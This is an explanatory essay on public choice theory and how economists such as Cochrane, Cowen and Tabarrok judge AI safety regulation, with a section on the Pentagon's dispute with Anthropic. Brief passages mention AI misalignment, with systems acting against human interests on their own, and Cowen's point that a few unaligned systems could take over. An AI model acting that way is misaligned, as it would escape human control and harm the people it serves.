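# Public choice, government failure and economists' views of AI safety regulation

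## Public choice, regulatory capture and government failure explained

Public choice uses the tools of economics to study politics, treating voters, politicians and officials as people who respond to incentives, much as economists treat shoppers and firms. The field took shape around 1960, and one of its main questions was why so many laws serve a narrow group at everyone else's expense. Many economists now apply its answers to AI safety rules, meaning legal duties to prevent severe harm from advanced AI through testing, disclosure, licensing or approval before release. They tend to expect that such rules will fail to work as intended or end up serving the industry, and that they will cost more than the harms they prevent. This expectation is a prior, a belief about a new regulation held before looking at its details. The theory behind it long predates modern AI, and its classic cases come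 from trucking, airlines, oil and electricity.

### Regulation as a cure for market failure

Public choice writers were reacting against the theory that governments should regulate to correct market failures, which is still the textbook reason for regulation. A market failure occurs when private exchange gives a poor result. For example, a factory might empty chemicals into a river and kill fish that someone downstream hoped to sell. The factory pays nothing for the fish, so it produces and pollutes more than it would if it bore the whole cost. Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* describes this kind of harm to third parties and three other sources of market failure: firms with too much market power, sellers who know far more than buyers, and shared resources, such as fishing grounds, that nobody has a reason to conserve.

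According to *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), most economists for most of the twentieth century followed the British economist A. C. Pigou in seeing the regulator as a benevolent planner who corrected market failures. This view described what a good regulator would do but didn't explain why a real one would want to do it.

### The same person in the shop and the polling booth

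James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock complained that political theorists had assumed, without much argument, that people pursue private gain in the market and the common good in politics. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they instead assumed that people bring the same values to both. An official may care about promotion, a quiet life or a larger budget as well as the public. A voter with a job and a family has little time to study the details of transport policy.

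The person in the model "may be egoist or altruist or any combination thereof", and the two authors saw politics as a form of exchange from which everybody can gain. People often mistake the theory for a claim that everyone is selfish or that government is theft. In the authors' example, Robinson Crusoe and Friday trade fish for coconuts, but they also gain by building one fortress together, since one is enough to protect both. In the chapter *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, they wrote that their theory could explain "only some undetermined fraction of collective action". Finding out how large that fraction is in any given case takes evidence, which later users of the theory have not always looked for.

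### Concentrated benefits, diffuse costs

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a shared interest is not enough to make a group act on it. Most later work on which interests win in politics builds on this argument.

Suppose a rule is worth $10 million to each of five firms and costs each of 100 million people $1. The firms gain $50 million and the public loses $100 million, so the country is $50 million worse off, and well-informed voters would reject the rule by a large majority in a referendum. But each firm has far more reason to act than someone who stands to lose $1. If a lobbying campaign costs $4 million and will probably succeed, a single firm would profit by paying for all of it. The five firms can also meet, split the bill and notice if one of them fails to pay.

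The citizen has a dollar at stake. Ten minutes spent reading about the rule is worth more than that to most people, so most never hear of it. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance. The few who do hear of it have little reason to contribute to a campaign against it. A $4 million campaign would need only four cents from each person and would save each of them a dollar, but anyone who keeps the four cents still gets the dollar if the others pay, and no single contribution will decide the result. Economists call this free riding. Olson explained in his later summary, the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), that with ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, and with a million, each gets a millionth.

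Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson found that the ones that last have a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. American farm organisations collect much of their dues from the rebates that farm co-operatives pay their members, and medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers have no comparable incentive, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

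The same argument applies to good rules. If a rule instead cost each of the five firms $10 million and saved each of 100 million people $1, the country would gain from it, but the firms would fight it and hardly anyone would lobby for it. Olson's logic therefore predicts that beneficial rules will be missing as readily as it predicts that harmful ones will exist. He described it as "a general statement of the logic of market failure". The free riding that leaves a river dirty also leaves the public unrepresented when the legislature considers rules about river pollution.

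### Stigler: industries acquire their regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied these ideas to regulatory agencies. He and Claire Friedland had studied the regulation of electric utilities and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers. To explain why such regulation existed and lasted, Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists now call this idea regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

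Stigler described regulation as a kind of market. The state has the power to coerce, which no firm has, and industries want to use it. They may ask for money, barriers against new competitors, restraints on rival products, or help in fixing prices. A political party can supply these in return for the votes and resources it needs. Stigler thought industries would usually prefer barriers to entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with every new refinery.

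Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared all 48 states and found looser weight limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways carried goods over long distances that trucks could not yet manage, and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The link with good roads does not fit pure capture well, since Stigler included road quality to reflect the public's worry about damage to the highways. His test of occupational licensing produced weaker results still, which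 he described as "not robust".

Stigler also conceded that some regulations hurt the industry they govern, but called them exceptional. That claim has held up worse than any other part of the theory. A retrospective in ProMarket lists first among the article's weaknesses that Stigler "overclaims" in his most famous line. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago colleague and an admirer, made a more useful correction in an essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, where he distinguished how a regulation begins from how it later operates. Industries resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the health, safety and environmental rules of the 1970s. But once an agency existed, the industry nearly always had a prominent part in what it did. On this reading, a company's opposition to a bill is poor evidence that the resulting agency will stay independent of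 it, and later influence over the agency is poor evidence that the company wanted the law.

### Peltzman's balance

Peltzman had already relaxed the theory in 1976, arguing that a politician who wants to stay in office will not give everything to one group, because each favour loses support elsewhere. *Interest Groups and the Antitrust Paradox* summarises the rule: legislators favour a group up to the point where the political gain from a little more favour equals the support they lose among everyone else.

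A regulated price shows how this works. Call the price *p*, the industry's profit π(*p*), and the politician's support *M*(*p*, π). Support falls when the price rises, because buyers object, and grows when profit rises, because the industry is grateful. The politician does best where

*M*<sub>π</sub> × π′(*p*) = −*M*<sub>*p*</sub>

The left side is the support that a slightly higher price gains through profit, and the right side is the support it loses among buyers. Since the right side is positive, π′(*p*) must be too, so the industry would earn more if the price rose above the one chosen. The politician therefore sets a lower price than the industry would. In this model capture is a matter of degree, and anything that makes the public angrier or better informed, such as a scandal, moves policy away from what the industry wants.

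The political balance can shift a lot. In 1971 Peltzman sat on a White House committee that wanted to open American freight transport to competition. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee in person that the truckers and their union had frightened Congress, and the plan was dropped. By 1975 inflation was high, the railways were costing the Treasury billions, and Ford, now President, had made the same reform a top priority. Congress enacted all of it within five years.

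### Rent-seeking, bootleggers and Baptists

Lobbying can also waste resources. Rent-seeking means spending effort to win gains through political favour instead of by producing something of value. In the example of the five firms, the rule moves $50 million from the public to the firms and destroys another $50 million. Each firm would be willing to spend up to $10 million to get the rule. If all five spend that much on lawyers and lobbyists who could have done useful work, the firms gain nothing overall and the country loses the full $100 million. Winning the favour also creates a group that will defend it. Tullock observed in *Achieving Deregulation* (1978) that people who stand to lose from a reform oppose it loudly unless somebody compensates them.

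Bruce Yandle added that an alliance between moral campaigners and businesses that profit from a rule often gets it passed. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls finding that many already knew it, and that some of the regulated companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut competitors for a day each week. Politicians who backed the laws could satisfy both groups.

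Critics of AI regulation are fond of the story of the bootlegger and the Baptist. The theory helps predict the form of a rule. Where both groups have a say, the rule is likely to restrain the bootlegger's rivals more than the bootlegger. But it is easy to read too much into the story, since the bootlegger's profit has no bearing on whether the Baptist is right about drink.

### What officials know, and what they get blamed for

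Even an agency free of all such pressure can fail because it lacks information. Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that the facts an economic planner needs are scattered among millions of people, much of them as local know-how that nobody writes down. Yandle describes petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although their managers knew which stacks would be cheap to clean and could have achieved the same total reduction for much less. Facts also change after rules are drafted. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many legal thresholds for AI models were drawn up before "reasoning" models appeared and would have missed them.

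The knowledge problem matters for how to write a rule as much as for whether to write one. In 1990 Congress capped total emissions that cause acid rain and let power plants trade allowances, so the plants that could cut emissions most cheaply made most of the cuts. According to Brookings, the costs were about 83% below the original forecast.

People also adapt to a rule, sometimes in ways that defeat it. American regulators required catalytic converters on cars to clean the exhaust. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so some drivers used leaded petrol and ruined the converters. Economists call such results unintended consequences, though many are quite easy to foresee by asking what the rule gives people an incentive to do.

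Regulators also have reason to avoid blame. Yandle came to think that they try to minimise trouble for themselves, such as visible mistakes, difficult enforcement and annoyed legislators. Suppose an official must decide on a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year but kill 10 patients through side effects. If the official approves it, the ten victims will be identifiable, with grieving relatives and perhaps a congressional hearing. Delaying it for a year would lead to 990 more deaths on balance, but those patients would die of their illness, and few of their families would ever connect the deaths with the agency. A cautious official therefore delays. This incentive is the main theoretical reason to expect too much caution from safety regulators, but it depends on which losses are visible. If a disaster has never happened, and a rule causes lay-offs or leads a company to move abroad, people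 see those losses but not the disaster the rule prevents, so the same official has reason to be lax.

### Demsetz and the fair comparison

Together, these ideas form a theory of government failure, in which state action leaves people worse off than the problem it was meant to fix, or than a feasible alternative would have. Harold Demsetz explained in 1969 why the alternative should be feasible. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length his description of the "nirvana approach", whose users measure an existing arrangement against an ideal, find a gap and declare the arrangement inefficient. Later writers named this error the nirvana fallacy. Demsetz's immediate target was the economist Kenneth Arrow, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. Demsetz wanted economists to compare arrangements that could exist, each with its own defects,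 and pick the one closest to the ideal.

Opponents of regulation often quote Demsetz, usually against people who point to a market failure and propose an agency as though it would work perfectly. His rule also applies to the opponents themselves. Someone who lists the ways an agency will go wrong, and concludes from that alone that the market should be left alone, has compared a real government with an ideal market. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, charges that Demsetz's own famous paper on property rights, published two years before his attack on Arrow, "exemplifies perfectly" the approach he condemned. For AI safety rules, a fair comparison would set a flawed agency beside the flawed alternatives that would operate without it, such as lawsuits after the fact, insurance and the developers' own promises.

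### Three different ways for a rule to fail

Writers in this tradition often conflate three claims: that rules cost more than expected, that they achieve nothing, and that they make the danger worse. The evidence for each is different. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that drug approval and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law impose costs that large firms bear more easily than small ones, and that these costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Peltzman allows that such rules may still improve health or safety on balance. Stigler and Friedland's study of electricity supports the claim that a regulation achieved nothing, at least for the prices it was supposed to hold down.

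It is harder than it looks to show that a rule backfired, meaning that it raised the risk it was meant to lower. Yandle wrote that the catalytic converter scheme produced more emissions than a slight change to engines, or some other plan, would have. On that account the scheme was a government failure, because a better alternative was available, but this does not show that the air was dirtier than it would have been with no rule.

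The difference between a safety rule that costs more than expected, one that achieves nothing and one that backfires matters more when the potential harm is larger. A rule's net value is roughly the fall in the probability of the harm, times the size of the harm, minus the cost of the rule. Suppose a rule would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 3% to 2%, which is worth $1 billion a year, and its sponsors expect it to cost $300 million. If the cost triples to $900 million, the rule is still just worth having. If the rule achieves nothing, the country wastes whatever it costs. If it backfires and raises the chance to 4%, the country loses $1 billion a year on top of the cost. If the accident were ten times as large, the overrun would hardly matter, because the reduction in risk would be worth $10 billion a year. A useless rule would waste the same amount as before, but a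 backfire would lose the country $10 billion a year on top of the cost.

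## The case that AI safety rules will do more harm than good

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, says anyone who proposes a regulation should document a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and consider how regulation itself tends to fail. He and Bourne applied this test to AI in July 2026 on the podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A week earlier, prominent economists had called for "guardrails" in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Cochrane's first response to the statement, according to Axios, was "You must be kidding". On the podcast he complained that the statement's supporters had named no market failure beyond the possibility that AI "could do something".

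Most supporters of AI safety rules could accept this test, and its first step is not hard to meet for catastrophes. Suppose a company releases a model that helps someone make a weapon. The company bears almost none of the harm, and no company owns enough to compensate a million victims. Tabarrok (2024) makes one of the harshest cases against AI rules in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, but still grants that private development involves "large externalities" (effects on third parties). The harder question is whether a government would reduce that harm or add to it.

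### Cochrane's case for waiting

Cochrane made the longer version of his argument in a 2024 essay, *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*, which Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes at length and with approval. The essay starts from the poor record of forecasting. Nobody foresaw what movable type, the steam engine or the airliner would do to society, and historians still argue about whether the industrial revolution helped democracy. The economist Daron Acemoglu had written that new technology disrupts complex social relations in unforeseen ways, and that society should therefore pay more attention to AI and not leave it to entrepreneurs. Cochrane accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion, because regulators can't foresee the consequences either.

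This argument extends Hayek's point about scattered knowledge to the future. It is stronger for some consequences than for others. An official in 1830 could not have predicted what railways would do to family life, but any engineer knew that a boiler might burst. A rule against a particular hazard requires forecasting only that hazard, which is a much narrower task than forecasting how society will change.

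Cochrane would rather regulate AI as people gain experience with it. Looms, cars and aeroplanes all hurt people at first, and in his account people dealt with the dangers as they appeared, when they could compare a rule's costs and benefits. He doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a modern airliner without killing air travel. He also lists technologies that societies gave up out of fear, including nuclear power and genetically modified crops. His oldest example is the Chinese treasure fleet of the early 1400s, whose ships were far larger than any Europeans would have for centuries. The emperors worried that merchants would threaten their power, so they banned ocean voyages in 1430 and left the seas to Europe. His argument is that rules cost more than expected, mostly in lost growth.

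How widely the argument applies depends on how powerful AI becomes. Cochrane told Bourne he hoped AI would be a defining technology of the age, as the steam engine was of the 1830s, but pointed out that even the biggest inventions have never raised long-run growth to 10 or 15% a year. Someone who expects AI to be about as important as the steam engine has little reason to fear an irrecoverable disaster, so it makes sense for them to wait. People who fear catastrophe usually expect something much more powerful, so they disagree with Cochrane about AI's power at least as much as about government.

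In the 2024 essay, Cochrane ranks AI against other dangers and accuses worriers of "narrow-focus bias". He argues that people can think of plenty of dangers when asked about AI, but would name a major war, a deadly pandemic or political breakdown first if asked what threatens society. He attaches no probabilities to this ranking, and he counts pandemics and AI as separate dangers, although one of the main fears about AI is that it will help people make new viruses. He then writes that an engineered virus almost certainly caused the last pandemic, which many scientists dispute, and that gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, was what needed regulating. This supports acting before an accident, because on his account anyone who waited for experience with engineered viruses would have waited until Covid-19.

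### Who would do the regulating

Cochrane complains that calls to regulate AI seldom say who would do it. He doubts that the authorities who mishandled the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic would do better with a technology they understand less. He also warns of regulatory capture, since industries, as Stigler argued, use regulation to keep out newcomers. He says that when the US government deregulated airlines, trucks and telephones, the warnings about safety and consumer harm proved wrong, and regulation turned out to have damaged innovation. Those reforms mostly removed controls on prices, routes and entry. Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules in force when it freed air fares, so airline deregulation is better evidence against economic controls than against safety rules.

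Cochrane believes that large AI companies now want the same kind of protection. A company may spend $100 billion on a model with a "half-life" of about six months, and it fears newcomers that can build on the idea cheaply. A costly approval process would help keep them out. If approval cost $50 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5% of it on approval, while a start-up with $20 million could not apply. Such capture raises prices and slows innovation, but it can occur as easily with a rule that prevents disasters as with one that doesn't. Cochrane does not argue that a market with fewer developers would be more dangerous.

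Matthew Petti, a journalist at the libertarian magazine Reason, argues in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026) that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of both an understanding of AI and the tools to defend against its misuse. Whether such a ban would make people less safe depends on whether open access to powerful models helps attackers or defenders more. The answer may differ between computer security, where a defender can patch a flaw in an afternoon, and biology, where a vaccine takes months.

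Cochrane proposes competition under the rule of law instead of a regulator, with the press, universities and the rest of civil society spotting problems as they occur. Eugene Volokh, a law professor and Cochrane's colleague at Hoover, reprinted this conclusion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* and described himself as "somewhat more worried". Demsetz's rule that economists should compare real arrangements also applies to competition. Competition rewards a company for fixing problems its customers notice, but it does much less about a rare disaster that would mostly hit people who never bought the product.

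### Approval before release as censorship

Cochrane's most distinctive objection is to pre-release approval, which would require developers to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model. Bourne compared such a regulator to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, and asked what could go wrong. Cochrane replied that a chatbot is a means of communication, because developers train it on what people have written and it passes their knowledge on to others. He said that governments censor a means of communication when they control it in advance, and that an official deciding whether a model is "safe" will start by asking it who won the 2020 election or what happened at Tiananmen Square. He added that Chinese officials already do this.

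An old worry about requiring government approval before publication is that officials will use it to control speech, and the same worry applies to AI models. England required a licence for printed books until 1695, and American courts are more hostile to restraints before publication than to penalties afterwards. A drug regulator can count deaths and measure blood pressure, but an AI regulator has no such measure for an answer about vaccine policy, and a vague standard leaves officials free to enforce their own politics. Officials would also have a great deal of leverage, because a company with a $100 billion model awaiting approval would probably change a few answers to get it.

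Cochrane's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. In 2024 he cited *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts, as an example of government censorship by threat. The Supreme Court ruled that year that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. In 2026 he complained that chatbots already give "the party line" on vaccines. If they do, their American developers chose this without any approval regime, which suggests that having no regulator does not guarantee open models either.

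According to the censorship argument, AI safety regulation would harm freedom of speech even if the regulator prevented every disaster. The argument is strongest against a law that tells an agency to judge whether a model is safe without defining what counts as safe. If Congress confined the agency to measuring whether a model can help design a pathogen or break into a power grid, officials would have far less room to ask about elections, though public choice writers would expect somebody to lobby for wider tests within a few years. A duty to report accidents or pay for damage would hardly raise the problem.

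The Cato interview is mostly about jobs, with some discussion of growth and interest rates, and does not mention extinction or loss of human control. When Bourne mentions cyberattacks, fraud and military misuse, Cochrane ranks "unknown unknowns" above all of them and then returns to employment. He comes closest to discussing catastrophe when he lists earlier alarms about overpopulation, vanishing resources and the climate, and jokes that the public needs a new one every five years. A record of false alarms is a good reason to discount the next warning, but he does not say by how much.

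### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, addresses the risk of catastrophe directly in "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", which he published on his blog in March 2023. The Free Press reprinted it that May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). Cowen writes that most living Americans have known only an unusual calm, with their country dominant abroad and no radical change in technology, and that AI is about to end it. He argues that nobody can predict what AI will bring, just as nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea what the printing press would bring. The press helped to bring about the scientific revolution and perhaps the Wars of Religion. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

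Cowen also distrusts the way people talk themselves into fear. It is easier to describe how a thing might break than how it holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become pessimists. This bias is real, but pointing it out leaves the probability of catastrophe unknown, not low. Nor is Cowen agnostic about everything, since he predicts in the same essay that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

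Not knowing how AI will turn out would not by itself justify going ahead with it. Cowen imagines a critic who asks whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the old calm is ending whatever Americans do about AI. He was blunter in a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023). He said he could "see the case" for stopping all progress in AI if someone could do it by waving a magic wand. But he argued that nobody can, because the United Nations is powerless and China is developing AI too, so the remaining choice is whether the United States or China comes first.

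In effect, Cowen argues that an American rule strict enough to slow AI would backfire, leaving the world with what he calls a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The argument holds only if the rule makes American developers lose their lead, if the Chinese developers who overtake them are less careful, and if the two governments can't agree on limits. Cowen defends the third condition in a couple of sentences, pointing to the failures of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, and assumes the other two. Whether American developers would lose their lead depends largely on the rule. A developer with a six-month lead would still be ahead after three weeks of testing, but almost certainly not after a three-year moratorium.

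In the St Andrews talk, Cowen also made a serious argument that safety measures might achieve nothing. Even if alignment worked in 97% of cases, he said, the other 3% could still take over, because the outcome depends on the least safe system. If 30 powerful systems each independently had a 97% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be 0.97<sup>30</sup>, or about 40%. A rule that covered only half the developers would leave much of that danger in place. The same arithmetic favours a strict rule that covers every developer, since raising each system's chance to 99.9% would raise the chance that all 30 are safe to 97%. Cowen has nonetheless helped to fund some alignment research, and his 2023 essay supports more of it.

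His later comments are mostly about the state. According to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the government over a risk that is far from certain. In July 2026 he signed the economists' statement that had annoyed Cochrane. This disappointed the economist David Henderson, who thought the statement's call to "steer" AI sounded like government control. In October, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), he argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because later rules may become excessive.

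### Light rules and fifty tollbooths

Two free-market arguments from the autumn of 2026 leave room for some regulation. In one, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) writes for Cato that members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed AI laws, but that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers a light touch. Londoño sees an opening for a modest law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The worry is again the harm strict rules would do, chiefly to growth. As in Peltzman's reasoning, opposing pressures produce a rule somewhere between what each side wants.

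Patrick McLaughlin, an economist at the Hoover Institution, is more concerned with the number of rules. In Hoover's October podcast *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), he warns of a "50-state tollbooth problem" and compares AI developers to shippers on the medieval Rhine. In a simple model, 100 boats a day would use a river if it were free, and each penny of total toll drives one away. A single lord controlling the river would earn most by charging 50 pence, and 50 boats would pass. If nine lords each set their own toll to earn as much as they can, each will charge 10 pence, because none of them counts the traffic his toll takes from the other eight. The total toll is then 90 pence, and only 10 boats pass. The nine lords together collect 900 pence a day, compared with 2,500 for the single lord, and the shippers are also far worse off.

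The comparison with tollbooths is loose, because state legislators do not collect revenue from safety tests, but they too may ignore the burden their rule adds to that of other states' rules. The result is higher costs and slower growth. This argument does not involve catastrophe or any claim that the rules fail to work. If anything, the tollbooth problem is a reason to prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones.

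### Tabarrok's claim that government adds to the danger

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, goes much further. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI could destroy humanity, but still concludes that governments should stay out because their involvement would make the worst outcomes more likely. He divides the danger into misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI system acts against human interests on its own. He argues that governments are bad at protecting people from either.

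Tabarrok first argues that officials think short-term. They look after their own careers, and most victims of an extinction would live abroad or be born after the next election, so officials will neglect them. He cites public debt and climate change, where governments subsidise fossil fuels and avoid a carbon tax. His point about foreign victims is weak, because a government that cared only about Americans would still have reason to prevent more than 300 million deaths. His point about future victims is stronger, but it loses force as the danger gets closer, because a catastrophe within five years would kill the officials and the people who vote for them.

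Companies may be no more far-sighted than governments. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), and Tabarrok answered that asset prices make owners care about the future. A farmer about to retire will not ruin the soil, because a buyer would pay less for the farm. This holds for harm to the farm itself, but a farmer whose chemicals poison the next valley loses nothing on the sale unless somebody makes him pay. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would similarly fall on people other than the company's owners.

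The argument depends most on its next step, which concerns governments' military ambitions. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power while they raced one another to build the bomb, and Tabarrok expects them to do the same with AI, holding back private developers while they pursue autonomous weapons, predictive policing and propaganda. He argues that regulation might slow AI overall but would cause a "relative speed up" of its most dystopian uses. If civilian AI advances by 90 units a year and military AI by 10, a rule that halves civilian progress raises the military share from 10% to 18% but gives the army no more AI than before. The army may well have less, since armies borrow heavily from commercial research. For the larger share to mean greater danger, the rule would also have to divert chips and engineers to the military, or give the government control over the developers themselves.

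Tabarrok also sees no electoral reward for preventing misalignment. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate committee in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Tabarrok concludes that politicians will use any alarm about AI to benefit groups that are already well organised, as Olson would have predicted. The hearing is good evidence of what senators cared about in 2023. By October 2026, however, the Hoover Institution was introducing McLaughlin's podcast with polls in which the public wanted more oversight of AI, so the reward for at least looking active had grown, although politicians can still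 earn it by passing a law that achieves nothing.

Safety rules might backfire even if campaigners succeed in getting them passed. Tabarrok treats the environmental movement of the 1970s as the most that AI safety campaigners could hope for. One of its great successes was the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. According to Tabarrok, oil and gas projects and highways now enjoy exemptions that solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail lack, so a law meant to protect the environment obstructs the switch to clean energy. He expects any permit system for AI models to backfire in the same way. The example shows a serious government failure, because the exemptions could have been drafted better. It is less clear that the law has backfired, because the same procedures have also delayed pipelines and coal mines,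 and Tabarrok does not estimate whether emissions would be lower without the law. He also leaves out the Clean Air Act, which came from the same movement in the same year.

If Tabarrok's premises hold, safety rules make a catastrophe more likely. Opponents can't answer him by pointing out how bad a catastrophe would be, because a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to reject rules that make it more likely. This makes his argument the most important one against AI safety rules, and the one that most needs evidence.

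### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government came into conflict with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the later events, based on a court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth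 formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work either.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the department had ample support for its view of the risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary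 "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected in November that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

The conflict supports Tabarrok's argument about military incentives. The government wanted fewer limits on military AI than the developer did, and it cut the developer off when it would not give way. An administration that also had to approve every new model would have a much stronger threat, and could use it against companies that never wanted its contracts.

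But the Pentagon did not need an AI safety rule to do any of this. It acted as a customer, and the designation that the appeals court upheld rested on a 2018 procurement law. The conflict is evidence of what one government wants from AI, and a reason not to give that government broad discretion, but it does not show that a duty to test models or disclose the results would lead to more autonomous weapons. It also reveals a weakness in leaving safety to developers, because the limits in dispute were contract terms that a powerful customer could press the company to drop. If Congress had banned the same uses, a demand for "any lawful use" would not have covered them.

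### Caplan on totalitarianism, and a price for delay

Long before modern AI, Bryan Caplan, also an economist at George Mason, described the worst way government control could go wrong. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian order could take over the world and last. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, as Caplan noted in a preview for Econlib (2005). The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao died. A world state could last longer, since its people would have no freer neighbour to escape to or compare it with.

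Writing for Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for world government, and that anyone who wants countries to unite against a threat should ask whether unification is "the greater threat". He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over this and that readers who did were taking him too seriously. If a world government became a tyranny, safety rules would have replaced one catastrophe with another. This is a strong objection to schemes that put all advanced AI under a single authority, or give one body control of the world's AI chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed one such scheme in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, a United Nations project with a monopoly on research into human-level AI. But his minimal proposal was that companies should tell the public what their internal systems can do, and it is hard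 to see how that would lead to tyranny.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in the same discussion that the strictest rules have a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. Ngo saw that people's views on this trade-off depend on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is to begin with. Suppose a strict regime would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but add a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 80% would probably accept, because the regime cuts that risk by 40 percentage points, but someone who puts it at 10% has no reason to, because the 5-point reduction only offsets the added risk of tyranny.

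*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of very short stories in which a rule makes matters worse, some of them deliberately incompatible with one another. Such stories are useful to anyone drafting a law, but they don't include probabilities, and neither do the arguments of Cochrane, Cowen and Tabarrok. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who opposes very strong controls on AI, estimated how many deaths a delay could cause. About 0.7% of the world's people, or some 56 million, die each year. If advanced AI would prevent most of those deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it for a year would lead to up to that many more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. New cures take years to reach patients, however,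 and allowing for this would lower the threshold. Barnett thought a pause might plausibly meet even the 0.7-point threshold, though he doubted the explanations people had given for how it would make AI safer.

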